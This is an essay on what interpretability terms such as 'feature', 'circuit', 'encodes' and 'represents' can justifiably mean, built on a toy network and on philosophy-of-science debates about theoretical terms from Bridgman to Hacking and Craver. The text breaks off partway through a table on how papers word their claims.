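# Which terms may be used to explain the insides of neural networks

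## What can be read off a network and what has to be inferred

A neural network is a computer program that does arithmetic on a very large collection of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts little by little until the program does its task well. Developers design the training procedure but not the network it produces, and for the most part they do not know how the finished network gets its answers. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability examine the insides of trained networks and try to describe how the networks turn inputs into outputs.

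Descriptions of a network's insides rely on a few words: "feature", "circuit", "encodes" and "represents". Researchers disagree about what these words mean and how much evidence justifies using them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that satisfying formal definitions of a feature are elusive, although the field's most popular family of methods is meant to find features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims.

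### The numbers anyone can print out

A network contains two kinds of internal number, weights and activations. A weight is a fixed number that sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. An activation is a number the network computes while processing a particular input, so it changes from one input to the next. The network computes in layers, each of which combines the activations it receives according to its weights, usually applies a simple rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes on the result. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations.

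Anyone who has a copy of the network can print out all of these numbers exactly, for any input. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers have far less access to biological brains. Researchers still have to infer what the numbers are for, because the printout doesn't include that information.

A network with two activations is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose Z is 1 when the input sentence is in French and 0 otherwise, and both activations, h1 and h2, equal Z. The weight to the output is 3 from h1 and 0 from h2, so the network outputs 3 for French sentences and 0 for all others.

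This is a simpler variant of an example in the appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The network in that example takes three whole numbers i, j and k, and its three internal parts hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. Only the middle part feeds the output. The other two hold information that the network doesn't use, as h2 does here.

### Reading with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. The researcher runs many labelled inputs through the network, records the activations at some layer, and fits the classifier (often logistic regression) to predict the labels. If the probe also predicts the labels of new inputs well, the property is said to be "decodable" from that layer. Researchers have done this for parts of speech, sentence structure, gender and many other properties.

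A probe that predicts "French" when h2 is above one half is always correct. The same rule applied to h1 is also always correct, so probing cannot distinguish the activation that produces the output from the one that has no effect.

A low probe score is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the kind of probe. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a case where one activation carries two independent yes-or-no properties, h = f1 − f2, each present with a small probability p. The best linear probe explains exactly half of the variance in either property, however rare the properties are. On the same activation, a probe that can also replace negative numbers with zero explains a share of 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99% when p is one in a hundred.

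### Changing something and watching the output

An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights. Ablation removes a part, for instance by setting it to zero. Patching replaces a part's value with the one it had on a different input. Steering shifts activations along a chosen direction.

| Change | Output when Z = 0 | Output when Z = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate h2 (set it to 0) | 0 | 3 |
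| Ablate h1 (set it to 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Patch h2 from an input with the opposite Z | 0 | 3 |
| Patch h1 from an input with the opposite Z | 3 | 0 |
| Steer h2 (add 1) | 0 | 3 |
| Steer h1 (add 1) | 3 | 6 |

So the output depends on h1 and not on h2. However, the network never produces the 6 in the last row on a real input. Steering can push a network into states that its ordinary inputs do not reach, and its behaviour in those states may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

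In a network this small, looking at the weights would have answered the question without any experiment. Large networks pass activations through many non-linear layers, so a zero weight as revealing as the one for h2 is seldom easy to see.

Something very like h2 appears in real networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recover the count with high accuracy from the activations at the objects' positions, yet patching those activations no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, patching changes the answer although probes recover little about the count. Language researchers had earlier found the same gap with amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures the effect on behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises that work as showing that a probe's score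 need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task.

The effect of an intervention can also be hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between word positions), later parts partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect may therefore mean that the ablated part did little, or that other parts compensated for it. A large effect shows that the part matters but doesn't show what it does.

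### Four things called a feature

A "feature" is a unit that researchers suppose the network uses to represent something, but they apply the word to different objects. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list four uses within mechanistic interpretability alone: a neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit.

Researchers first used individual neurons as the unit of explanation, and some still do. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines features as interpretable properties encoded in neurons, ideally one property per neuron. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars.

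That led people to study directions. A layer with a thousand neurons has a thousand activations, which together specify a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction is a line through that space along which a property may vary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Treating features as directions also allows for superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

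Researchers have no list of the directions, so they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to propose one. Its encoder turns the activations of the model under study into a much longer list of numbers, and its training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one input. Its decoder then rebuilds the original activations from the few that remain. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the result as an approximate decomposition into a weighted sum of directions. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Many papers call its entries "features", but others prefer "latents" because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, "feature" already has too many meanings. "Latent" is also the more cautious word and the better one here, because it doesn't assume that the entry is a feature of the model. The approximation is rough. Sharkey and colleagues report that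 when researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million latents, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

In the remaining use, researchers who build circuits out of latents call each node a feature. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a particular task. One well-known circuit is a group of attention heads that lets a language model identify the indirect object of a sentence, the person who receives something.

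In the toy network the four uses come apart.

| "Feature" means | What stands for Z | Does changing it alter the output? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A neuron | h1, and equally h2 | Yes for h1, no for h2 |
| A direction | Every direction in the plane except one | Yes, unless it runs exactly along h2 |
| A dictionary element | One latent, pointing equally along h1 and h2 | Yes |
| A circuit node | h1 alone | Yes |

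The middle two rows need some arithmetic. On real inputs, (h1, h2) is always (0, 0) or (1, 1), so a probe that reads a·h1 + b·h2 gets (a + b)·Z and can recover Z unless a + b is zero. Steering by one unit of (a, b) moves the output by 3a. The one exceptional direction is h1 − h2. Its value is always zero on real inputs, so a probe can't recover anything from it, but steering along it still moves the output, as in the vision models' middle-layer puzzle.

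A sparse autoencoder can rebuild both points perfectly with a single latent on the diagonal, and the pressure to keep few latents active favours this over separate latents for h1 and h2. Removing the latent changes the output from 3 to 0, so it passes the intervention test even though it includes h2 as well as h1.

All four uses of "feature" share another ambiguity. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that the word sometimes means the thing inside the model and sometimes the property of the input that this thing stands for. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. A question about "the French feature" might be about h1 or about the Frenchness of the sentence, and these are different questions.

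### An instrument, a supposed thing and a claim about parts

"Probe", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different kinds of things, although glossaries tend to list them together. A probe is an instrument that a researcher builds outside the network. Nobody doubts that it exists, so the only question is what conclusions its readings support. A feature is something researchers suppose exists in the network, and they can be wrong, because there may be no such unit or the network may divide things up differently. The parts of a circuit certainly exist, since anyone can list the attention heads and the weights between them, but the claim that these parts work together in a particular way to do a particular job can be false.

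Different kinds of evidence count against probes, circuits and features. A bad probe needs to be replaced with a better one. A circuit claim fails if the chosen parts, run without the rest of the network, don't reproduce the behaviour. It is much less clear what would count against a feature, and much of the dispute over vocabulary comes from this uncertainty.

### Three demands on a term

People who object to a term in this field may be asking that it name something observable, that claims using it be checkable, or that it name a concrete part of the network. Philosophers of science have argued over similar demands for words like "electron". People often make these demands together, but a term can meet one and fail another.

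A latent's value on any input can be observed directly, but the latent is not part of the model under study. A second network computes it, and the model runs exactly as before if that network is deleted. Sharkey and colleagues make a related point about the directions in the dictionary, which describe the activations that pass through the network's mechanisms, while the weights and non-linear rules make up the mechanisms themselves.

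We can check whether a property is "decodable". As the case of h = f1 − f2 shows, the term describes a relation between some activations, a set of inputs and a type of classifier, not a part of the network.

A term can also be untestable even when it refers to a concrete part of a network. For example, someone might call neuron 412 in layer 9 the danger neuron. The neuron exists and anyone with access to the network can print its activations, but no experiment can test the label until someone defines which inputs count as dangerous and what result would be evidence against it.

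A description of a procedure, such as "the network works out Z and triples it", doesn't refer to anything visible on the printout. It doesn't refer to any single part either, since a network with the roles of h1 and h2 exchanged would do the same thing. But it is easy to check, because it predicts the output for every input. Hu and colleagues cite findings that the algorithms circuits carry out stay relatively consistent over training and across model sizes, even when the particular components change. If that holds widely, a strict demand for concrete parts would rule out the more stable description and keep the less stable one. The demand for observability is easier to defend, because two researchers with the same network will always agree about an activation, though they will agree about little else if they go no further than what they can observe.

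Of the three, checkability looks hardest to give up.

### Which words describe h2

Some terms are safe to use. Z correlates with h2 and is decodable from it, but the network does not use h2, and h2 is not part of the circuit that produces the output.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the weakest, where some decoder does better than guessing, to the strongest, where an account predicts the results of new interventions. The two lowest levels fit h2, because Z is present in it and a probe can read Z accurately. But h2 fails the level at which changing the feature must change behaviour. A level in between tests whether the model still behaves normally when a reconstruction replaces its activations. That test is uninformative for this network, because a reconstruction could fill h2 with noise and still pass.

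Whether h2 is a feature depends on the definition. It is one under the definition in *Unboxing the Black Box* and for Joshi and colleagues, who deliberately count any subspace as a feature and leave its meaning to further evidence. It is not one for Barez and colleagues, who reserve the word for structures whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

People disagree less openly about "encodes." *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* says that parts of its example network "perfectly" encode their numbers, even though those parts have no effect on the network's output. Many readers would take the word to mean that the information is there for some purpose.

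The sources conflict over the word "represents". Hu and colleagues count information as represented when it can be decoded, and treat whether the network uses it as a separate question, so for them h2 represents Z. Joshi and colleagues hold that decoding alone is not enough to claim that a model represents something. Williams and colleagues take a representation to be an internal component whose function is to carry information and thereby drive behaviour. Since h2 drives nothing, it is hard to see how it could qualify. All three groups would predict the same result for every experiment in the table of interventions, so another experiment on h2 would not settle their disagreement.

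## What science has required of terms for unobserved things

Physicists and psychologists argued for decades about terms for unobserved things. Scientists use electrons, electric fields and a rat's expectation of food in their explanations, though nobody sees any of the three. From the 1920s onwards, scientists and philosophers proposed rules for when such terms are acceptable, and most of these rules revised an earlier one.

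### One word for each measurement

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who studied materials under extreme pressure, reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones to measure them. He also drew a lesson from Einstein, who showed that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on how the observer is moving. Earlier physicists had assumed there was a single answer, without asking how anyone would find it.

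In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman concluded that scientists should define their concepts by procedures, writing that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". For example, the length of a house lot is the number of times you can lay a measuring rod end to end along it. Newton's absolute time, which supposedly flows evenly whatever any clock does, has no such procedure, so Bridgman called it meaningless rather than non-existent.

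An operational definition leaves little to argue about. Someone might call an activation "French-decodable" if a logistic regression trained on it correctly labels at least 95% of new sentences. In the toy network, both h1 and h2 meet this definition, and anyone can repeat the measurement to check.

A rod can measure short distances, but astronomers measure the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light. Bridgman accepted that these two sets of operations define two concepts, which strictly speaking need two names. He allowed one name for both, for convenience, if the procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used. By this rule, "the French feature" is a different concept for each method of finding it, whether a linear probe, a non-linear probe, patching or a particular sparse autoencoder.

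The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that Bridgman's rule would multiply concepts without end. He thought that science aims at a simple, unified account of things, and that the rule would fragment it. Bridgman doubted that nature had to be so unified. Bridgman's caution is partly justified for neural networks, because probing and patching give conflicting results about h2, and using one word for both results would hide the conflict.

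A different objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Donald Gillies, seems to me harder to answer than it first looks.

If a term means only the procedure used to measure it, nobody can ask whether the procedure measures the right thing. A probe on h2 would measure the French feature correctly by definition. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his equation of meanings with operations, read out of context, went too far. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, whose school had eagerly adopted operational definitions, wrote in chapter 28 of *Cumulative Record* (B. F. Skinner Foundation) that nobody could take the equation literally.

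### Soluble things that never get wet

Many scientific words describe what a thing would do under some condition, and these words cause trouble even when there is only one test. Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, took the example "soluble in water". The obvious definition in terms of observation is:

x is soluble = at every time t, if x is in water at t, then x dissolves at t.

In standard logic, an "if A then B" sentence is false only when A is true and B is false. Carnap's example is a wooden match that he burned up completely yesterday. The match was never in water and never will be, so the "if" part is always false and the whole condition is true. By this definition the match was soluble, although wood is not.

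In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Hempel (1958) finds the same fault in a definition from animal psychology. Edward Tolman and two colleagues wrote that a rat expects food at a place if, when it is hungry and the path it was trained on is blocked, it runs down the path that points straight at the food. Read as an ordinary "if" sentence, this definition implies that every rat that never enters the maze expects food there.

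A definition of "used" for activations can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an activation counts as used if the output changes whenever a researcher patches it from an input with the opposite Z. If nobody ever patches h2, then h2 counts as used, even if patching it would not have changed the output.

The natural fix is to write "would dissolve" instead of "dissolves". Hempel thought the notion of causal necessity behind "would" was too unclear to rely on, but philosophers have since worked out formal theories of statements with "would". Network researchers can also test these statements in cases where a chemist can't. A chemist can no longer test a match that has burnt, but anyone with a copy of the network can run a patch that was never run and see what would have happened.

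Carnap's own repair was to move the test condition to the front:

If x is in water at time t, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves at t.

He called this a reduction sentence. It implies nothing about the match, because the match never met the test condition. The sentence gives "soluble" a meaning only for things that someone puts in water, but scientists can extend that meaning by adding further laws. If they add that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble, experiments on other pieces of wood settle whether the match was soluble.

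Reduction sentences also deal with Bridgman's problem of many instruments. Carnap's example is electric current, which physicists can measure by the heat in the wire, the swing of a magnetic needle, or the amount of silver or hydrogen that the current separates out of a liquid. Bridgman would have counted four concepts, where Carnap has one term with four reduction sentences. Together, those sentences imply that the needle and the silver will give the same value for the current, which could turn out to be false. Introducing the term is therefore partly a convention and partly a claim about the world.

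The same holds for "feature". Suppose a researcher adopts two rules. The first is that if someone probes an activation, it carries the French feature if and only if the probe is accurate. The second is that if someone patches the activation, it carries the feature if and only if the output changes. Together, the rules imply that when an activation is both probed and patched, the probe is accurate if and only if the patch changes the output. h2 is a counterexample, so the researcher has to give up one of the rules.

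According to Carnap, scientists prefer to leave a term's untested cases open. A complete definition would decide all of these cases by fiat, and scientists would have to revoke it after the next discovery.

### Meaning from a whole theory

By 1956 Carnap had loosened the standard again. Under a reduction sentence, a single failed test can still be conclusive, since something that sits in water without dissolving is not soluble. According to Hempel's summary, Carnap thought that terms like "mass" and "electric current" work differently. The rules that connect them to observation cover only some cases, because a body may be too small to see or too large to handle. They also assume that nothing is interfering. A magnetic needle indicates a current in a nearby wire, but not during a magnetic storm. Ablation experiments can also be subject to interference, because later parts of a network can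 compensate for what a researcher removes.

On this later view, a term gets its meaning from the theory it belongs to and from rules that connect some parts of the theory to observation. Philosophers call this partial interpretation. Einstein had made a similar point when Bridgman complained that general relativity was not operational enough. He replied that not every assertion in a physical theory needs its own operational test.

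But the looser standard excludes very little. Lutz (2014), in *Carnap on empirical significance*, calls both of Carnap's criteria for terms, the chains of reduction sentences and the 1956 version, almost trivial. In an example from Hempel, L is a set of true generalisations about how animals learn, and P is the axioms of some unusual geometry, with all their terms left unexplained. Combining P with the rule "if P, then L" gives a partially interpreted theory that implies every generalisation in L but is worthless as a theory of learning. A vocabulary for neural networks could pass this standard and be just as useless. Hempel also required a good theory to have consequences that observation confirms, to organise them simply, and to suggest new laws.

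### Whether the words are needed at all

Skinner argued, more radically, that psychologists could leave out inner states. If an observable cause produces an inner state according to one law, and the inner state produces behaviour according to another, then the behaviour depends lawfully on the observable cause. Hempel turned this argument into what he called the theoretician's dilemma. If the terms of a theory establish connections among observable things, a law could state those connections directly, so the terms are unnecessary. If they don't establish such connections, they are certainly unnecessary.

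The argument seems to work for the toy network's inputs and outputs. The law "The network outputs 3 for French sentences and 0 for others" predicts everything the network does on ordinary inputs without mentioning its insides. It doesn't predict what happens when somebody ablates h1, but a few more laws about activations would predict that without mentioning features.

In 1953 the logician William Craig proved that one can remove any set of words from a theory and keep exactly the same consequences in the remaining words, provided the theory's axioms and rules are precise enough for a mechanical procedure to check a proof. He gave a general method for constructing the new theory, which uses only the remaining words. For a theory of neural networks that met this condition, one could remove "feature" and "circuit", keep every word for weights, activations and outputs, and still have a theory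 that implied all the same things about the numbers.

This is less damaging than it sounds. Craig's method lists the original theory's consequences that can be stated in the kept vocabulary and makes each of them an axiom, in at least one of its equivalent forms. The list is infinite even when a handful of axioms would have been enough, and nobody could construct it without first having the theory it replaces. Craig himself said that such axioms give no real insight. His proof also requires definite rules connecting the two vocabularies, and few claims about features come with rules that definite.

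Hempel's best reply concerns prediction from incomplete evidence. White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. It also ignites at 30°C. A chemist's theory might contain only these facts, plus the rule that anything with that ignition temperature will burst into flame in air warmer than 30°C. Even all five signs together don't prove that a sample is white phosphorus, so nothing about flames follows deductively from them. But a chemist who finds all five will infer that the sample is white phosphorus and expect it to catch fire. Craig's replacement theory can't support this inference. The original theory's only deductive consequences in observational terms are truths of logic, so the replacement has no empirical content.

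Researchers who talk about features often reason like this chemist. They find that a latent is active on French novels and news, and that steering along it makes a model write French. They call it a French feature and predict that it will also be active on French comments in code. The prediction doesn't follow logically from the observations. The word is worth keeping if such predictions succeed often enough, but Skinner's complaint is fair if they keep failing.

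### A theory of features without the word "feature"

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a neater way of removing theoretical terms, in work that appeared in 1931 after his death. He replaced each term with a variable and asserted that something fits the description. Here is a small theory of the French feature:

- The French feature is active on every French sentence and on no other sentence.
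- Whenever the French feature is active, the probe reads above one half.
- If a researcher removes the French feature, the network outputs 0 for French sentences.

Suppose that everyone already understands "active", "removes" and the rest, so that "the French feature" is the only new term. The Ramsey sentence is then:

There is something, f, such that for every sentence x: f is active on x if and only if x is French; if f is active on x, the probe reads above one half on x; and if x is French, the network outputs 0 on x after a researcher removes f.

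In symbols, with A for "is active on", F for "is French", P for the probe's reading and R for an output of 0 after removal:

∃f ∀x [(A(f, x) ↔ F(x)) ∧ (A(f, x) → P(x)) ∧ (F(x) → R(f, x))]

Ramsey's method preserves every consequence of the theory that doesn't contain the phrase "the French feature", such as the 
consequence that the probe reads above one half on every French sentence. It also keeps the claim that such a thing exists, which is why Hempel said that the method avoids hypothetical entities in letter but not in spirit. He still thought it was perhaps the most satisfactory way to understand what a theory asserts.

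The name is lost. Someone who later wants to add that the French feature also exists in a larger network has to do so inside the sentence that introduces f, because f means nothing outside it.

In the toy network, h1 makes the Ramsey sentence true but h2 doesn't, because ablating h2 changes nothing. The sparse autoencoder's single latent fits the sentence just as well as h1 does, so the sentence doesn't determine which of them is the feature.

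A Ramsey sentence can be true too easily. In a 1928 criticism of Bertrand Russell, the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that claims that something with a certain structure exists are nearly always true. Without the line about removal, h2 would satisfy the theory of the French feature. If f could also be any property at all, the input sentence's property of being in French would satisfy the theory, and that property is not in the network. Hempel's phosphorus theory is a more extreme case, because even a property that nothing has makes its Ramsey sentence true.

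David Lewis used Ramsey's idea to define the names that Ramsey had removed. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he divided a theory's vocabulary into old terms, which people already understand, and new terms, which the theory introduces. The old terms don't have to be observational. A new term names the one thing that fits the theory's description. For example, "the French feature" means the one f that satisfies the three lines above. If nothing comes close to fitting, or if several things fit, the term names nothing.

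By that standard, "the French feature" names nothing in the toy network, because h1 and the latent both fit. If researchers added that a feature must be a single neuron, the phrase would name h1. Under Lewis's method, researchers should therefore look for other things in the network that fit everything they have claimed about a feature before they call it "the" feature for some property.

### Summaries and hidden causes in psychology

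Psychologists had to decide how to treat terms like "drive" and "anxiety". In 1948 Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl proposed that the field was using two kinds of term without distinguishing them. An intervening variable only summarises observations, as electrical resistance does when it is understood simply as the ratio of voltage to current. Using a hypothetical construct, such as the electron, means supposing that some unobserved thing or process exists. An intervening variable is valid as long as the laws it summarises are true, but the thing a hypothetical construct refers to might not exist even if all the observed laws about it are true.

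One could define an activation's "French effect" as the average size of the change in the output when a researcher replaces that activation with its value from an input with the opposite Z. The effect is 3 for h1 and 0 for h2. It is an intervening variable because it only summarises the results of patching. Most people who say that a network has a French feature also suppose that some unit was there before anybody patched anything, and that this unit explains results from other experiments too.

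MacCorquodale and Meehl complained that psychologists would introduce a term as a harmless summary and later talk as if they had discovered a hidden cause. Researchers can easily make the same mistake with latents. A latent's value is a number that a researcher computes from the activations by a known formula. Saying that the model "is thinking about French" when the number is high is a much stronger claim, which the formula does not support.

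Hempel denied that the two kinds of term differ in whether they refer to anything. He argued that saying electrons or drives exist is roughly the same as saying that the theory about them is true. If the theory is true, all of its terms refer, including those that scientists have defined completely by observations. He may be right about reference, but MacCorquodale and Meehl's distinction is still useful for weighing evidence, because someone who supposes a hidden cause can be wrong in more ways than someone who reports an average.

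In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Meehl and Lee Cronbach described how to test a claim about a hidden cause when no single measurement settles it. A construct is a quantity, such as anxiety, that researchers infer from several indicators because they can't measure it directly. Cronbach and Meehl asked psychologists to write down the laws that link the construct to behaviour and to other constructs. They called this set of links a nomological network (the term is unrelated to neural networks). A questionnaire has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as those laws predict. If it measures anxiety, we might expect its scores to rise before an examination and to agree with the ratings of people who know the respondent well.

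The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the question of whether a measurement is valid to the failure of operationalism. The question is interesting only if the concept means more than the measurement does. Psychologists still kept operational definitions, but later psychologists used them as provisional statements of which indicators they would rely on.

When a prediction fails, the questionnaire may not measure anxiety, the supposed laws of anxiety may be wrong, or the experimenter may have made a mistake. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged all three possibilities, but their method has no automatic way to choose among them.

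In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made part of the method more exact by asking researchers to measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of traits that are supposed to differ. Researchers need both, since two scores can agree merely because both come from questionnaires. In the toy network, probing and patching agree about h1 and disagree about h2, so there is convergent evidence only for h1. A latent that is active on every French sentence might be equally active on Spanish and Italian ones. It would agree perfectly with other measures of Frenchness on a test set of French and English, but comparing it with measures of Spanish or Italian would show that it isn't specific to French.

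### Where observation stops

All of these standards assume that scientists can separate what they observe from what they infer. In 1962 Grover Maxwell argued that no principled line divides the two. People look through windows, spectacles, binoculars, weak microscopes and powerful ones, and observation does not suddenly become inference at any step. The position of any line depends on human eyes and the instruments of the day, and Maxwell thought that neither could determine what exists.

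Hilary Putnam attacked the division of words into observational and theoretical in the same year, in *What Theories Are Not*. "Red" is supposed to be an observational word, yet Newton applied it to particles of light too small for anyone to see. "Satellite" comes from a scientific theory, yet people can see satellites. So sorting words into two lists doesn't sort things into the observed and the unobserved. Putnam also denied that theoretical words get their meaning in any specially puzzling way, because people learn them as they learn other words, from speakers who already use them.

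Norwood Russell Hanson argued in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that what scientists observe depends on the theories they hold, which philosophers call the theory-ladenness of observation. Kepler thought that the earth moved and Tycho Brahe thought that the sun did, and Hanson claimed that, in a sense, they would not see the same thing at dawn. Observers can also come to agree because they have had the same training. Hempel gives an example in a footnote, citing the psychologist William Verplanck's guess that anyone who worked alongside Skinner and read his records with him would learn to make the distinctions that Skinner made.

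Hempel's arguments never needed a sharp line, since they work for any vocabulary that people already understand. But he too became unhappy with the standard account of theories. In *On Hempel on Hempel*, Lutz quotes lectures from around 1970 in which Hempel calls it misleading, though not strictly untenable.

In neural networks, part of the line between observed and unobserved things is unusually sharp. Two researchers who print out h1 will read the same digits whatever their theories. But Z is not on the printout, so someone has to assign its value, and two careful people could disagree about whether "He ordered the soup du jour" counts as French. Every probe score depends on such decisions, and theory gets into the data mostly through labels of this kind.

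In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen defended the distinction between the observable and the unobservable. He agreed that all scientific language is full of theory, so he applied the distinction to things instead of words. Something is observable if a human being in the right place could perceive it unaided. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut could go and look at them, but an electron in a cloud chamber is not, because people see only the trail of droplets. He accepted that some cases are borderline, since a vague word can still be usable if it has clear cases on both sides.

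Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is the view that science aims at theories that are correct about everything observable. A physicist can accept a theory of electrons and use it to explain things while believing only what it says about observable things, without having to deny that electrons exist. Critics have asked why belief should stop at the limits of human eyesight, and van Fraassen answers that believing more adds risk without adding evidence. His test is based on human perception, so it does not clearly settle how to treat a number in a computer's memory.

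Ian Hacking thought the debate had paid too much attention to theories and not enough to experiments. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he describes physicists who were looking for fractional electric charges on a small ball of niobium. They sprayed the ball with electrons or positrons to change its charge. Hacking concluded that anything one can spray is real. His considered criterion is a little stricter. Experimenting on a supposed thing doesn't establish that it exists, but when scientists can use it as a tool to find out about something else, they have excellent reason to believe in it. They can believe in it without believing any particular theory about it.

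If adding a direction to the activations reliably changes what a model writes, then the direction has effects. This is roughly what Hacking wanted, and it fits the way many people think about steering. But it doesn't show what the direction stands for or whether the network ever uses it, so it isn't enough to settle whether the direction is real. In the toy network, for example, steering along h1 − h2 changes the output although that direction carries no information on real inputs.

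Hacking's criterion also doesn't cover things that people can't manipulate, such as distant stars. It works best as a sufficient reason for belief, because anyone who treated it as a requirement would have to doubt most of astronomy.

### Words that cover a gap

A term can refer to something real and pass every test so far, yet explain very little. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, discussed this problem in *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006). On his account, to explain how a mechanism works is to describe its parts, what they do and how they are organised. Most explanations begin as sketches with pieces missing. A scientist can mark a missing piece openly with an empty box or a question mark, or can use what Craver calls a filler term, such as "encode", "process", "inhibit" or "represent", which makes the piece sound understood when it isn't.

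One of his main examples is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse. Their equations accurately predicted the impulse's shape and speed. To fit the flow of potassium, they used a variable raised to the fourth power, which one can picture as four particles that must all be in position before potassium can cross the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the good fit was not evidence for this picture. Later work on ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane, supplied the mechanism. Until then, a phrase like "the membrane activates its potassium conductance" described a change that scientists could measure and predict but could not explain.

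Craver would allow these words. Scientists need some way to refer to a step they haven't worked out, and "encodes" is a reasonable placeholder as long as they remember that it is one. The word does harm when they forget this and stop looking for the mechanism.

For part of the toy network, the claim "h1 encodes whether the sentence is French, and the network uses this" can be replaced exactly by "h1 is 1 for French sentences and 0 for others, and the network multiplies it by 3." But the replacement doesn't explain how h1 becomes 1 when the sentence is French. Earlier arithmetic must compute that number from the words of the sentence, and the example stipulates the result. In a real language model, that arithmetic is most of what a researcher would want to explain.

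## The view that wording must match the test that was run

Craver allowed "encodes" as a placeholder for a mechanism that nobody has worked out yet. But Joshi and colleagues want researchers to use the word only after an experiment that could support a claim about cause and effect, because readers can take it as such a claim.

On this view, anyone making a claim about a network's insides should state the exact quantity the claim is about, which statisticians call the estimand. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting refusal from layer 12 is a different quantity from the change in refusal rate when someone alters layer 12, though researchers might report either as "layer 12 encodes refusal". Researchers should also state which interventions they carried out and which alternative explanations their evidence leaves open.

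In one of their examples, sentiment and topic always change together in the data. Suppose every cheerful text is about films and every gloomy one is about politics. A latent that is active on the cheerful texts might track sentiment or topic. More data of the same kind won't settle which, so a careful report would mention both.

Joshi and colleagues argue that this is worth doing even when a method already works, because success in one setting often doesn't carry over to another. They cite findings that edits to a model's knowledge stop working when the question is reworded, and that probes fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Researchers who have listed the open alternatives know which of these failures to look for.

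### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The grades of evidence come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose "causal ladder" has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with a chat model that refuses some requests.

At the level of association, a researcher only observes. She labels each prompt by whether the model refused, and asks whether the activations h at some layer help to predict the outcome y:

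p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If they do, she can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might carry some other property, such as a threatening tone, that affects both h and the refusal.

At the level of intervention, she replaces h with a value h′ and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary refusal rate p(y). The "do" means she set the value herself. If the two differ, she can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She can't call the layer "the refusal mechanism", because changes elsewhere might have the same effect. She also can't assume the result holds for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

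A counterfactual question is about one particular event. For example, a researcher may ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that jailbroke it. She can't learn this from an intervention's average effect over many prompts. Suppose an intervention raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 in a hundred prompts. It may have turned 20 answers into refusals and done nothing else, or turned 50 answers into refusals and 30 refusals into answers. Also, a change that works for one prompt may not work for another.

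Joshi and colleagues think that most claims the field presents as counterfactual are actually intervention results. Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions is to infer the background circumstances of the actual event, change one thing, and work out what follows with the background held fixed. They argue that patching does only the second of these steps.

This seems too strict for claims about raw activations. Once the input and the weights are fixed, the only remaining unknown is the random choice of output words, and a researcher can fix that too. She can then rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what happens. The argument is stronger for claims about concepts. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, she first has to decide which activations amount to recognising harm and what else should change with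 them.

### How papers word their claims

To measure how often wording goes beyond evidence, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models. They graded each claim once for the method behind it and once for its wording.

| Rung | Typical methods | Typical words |
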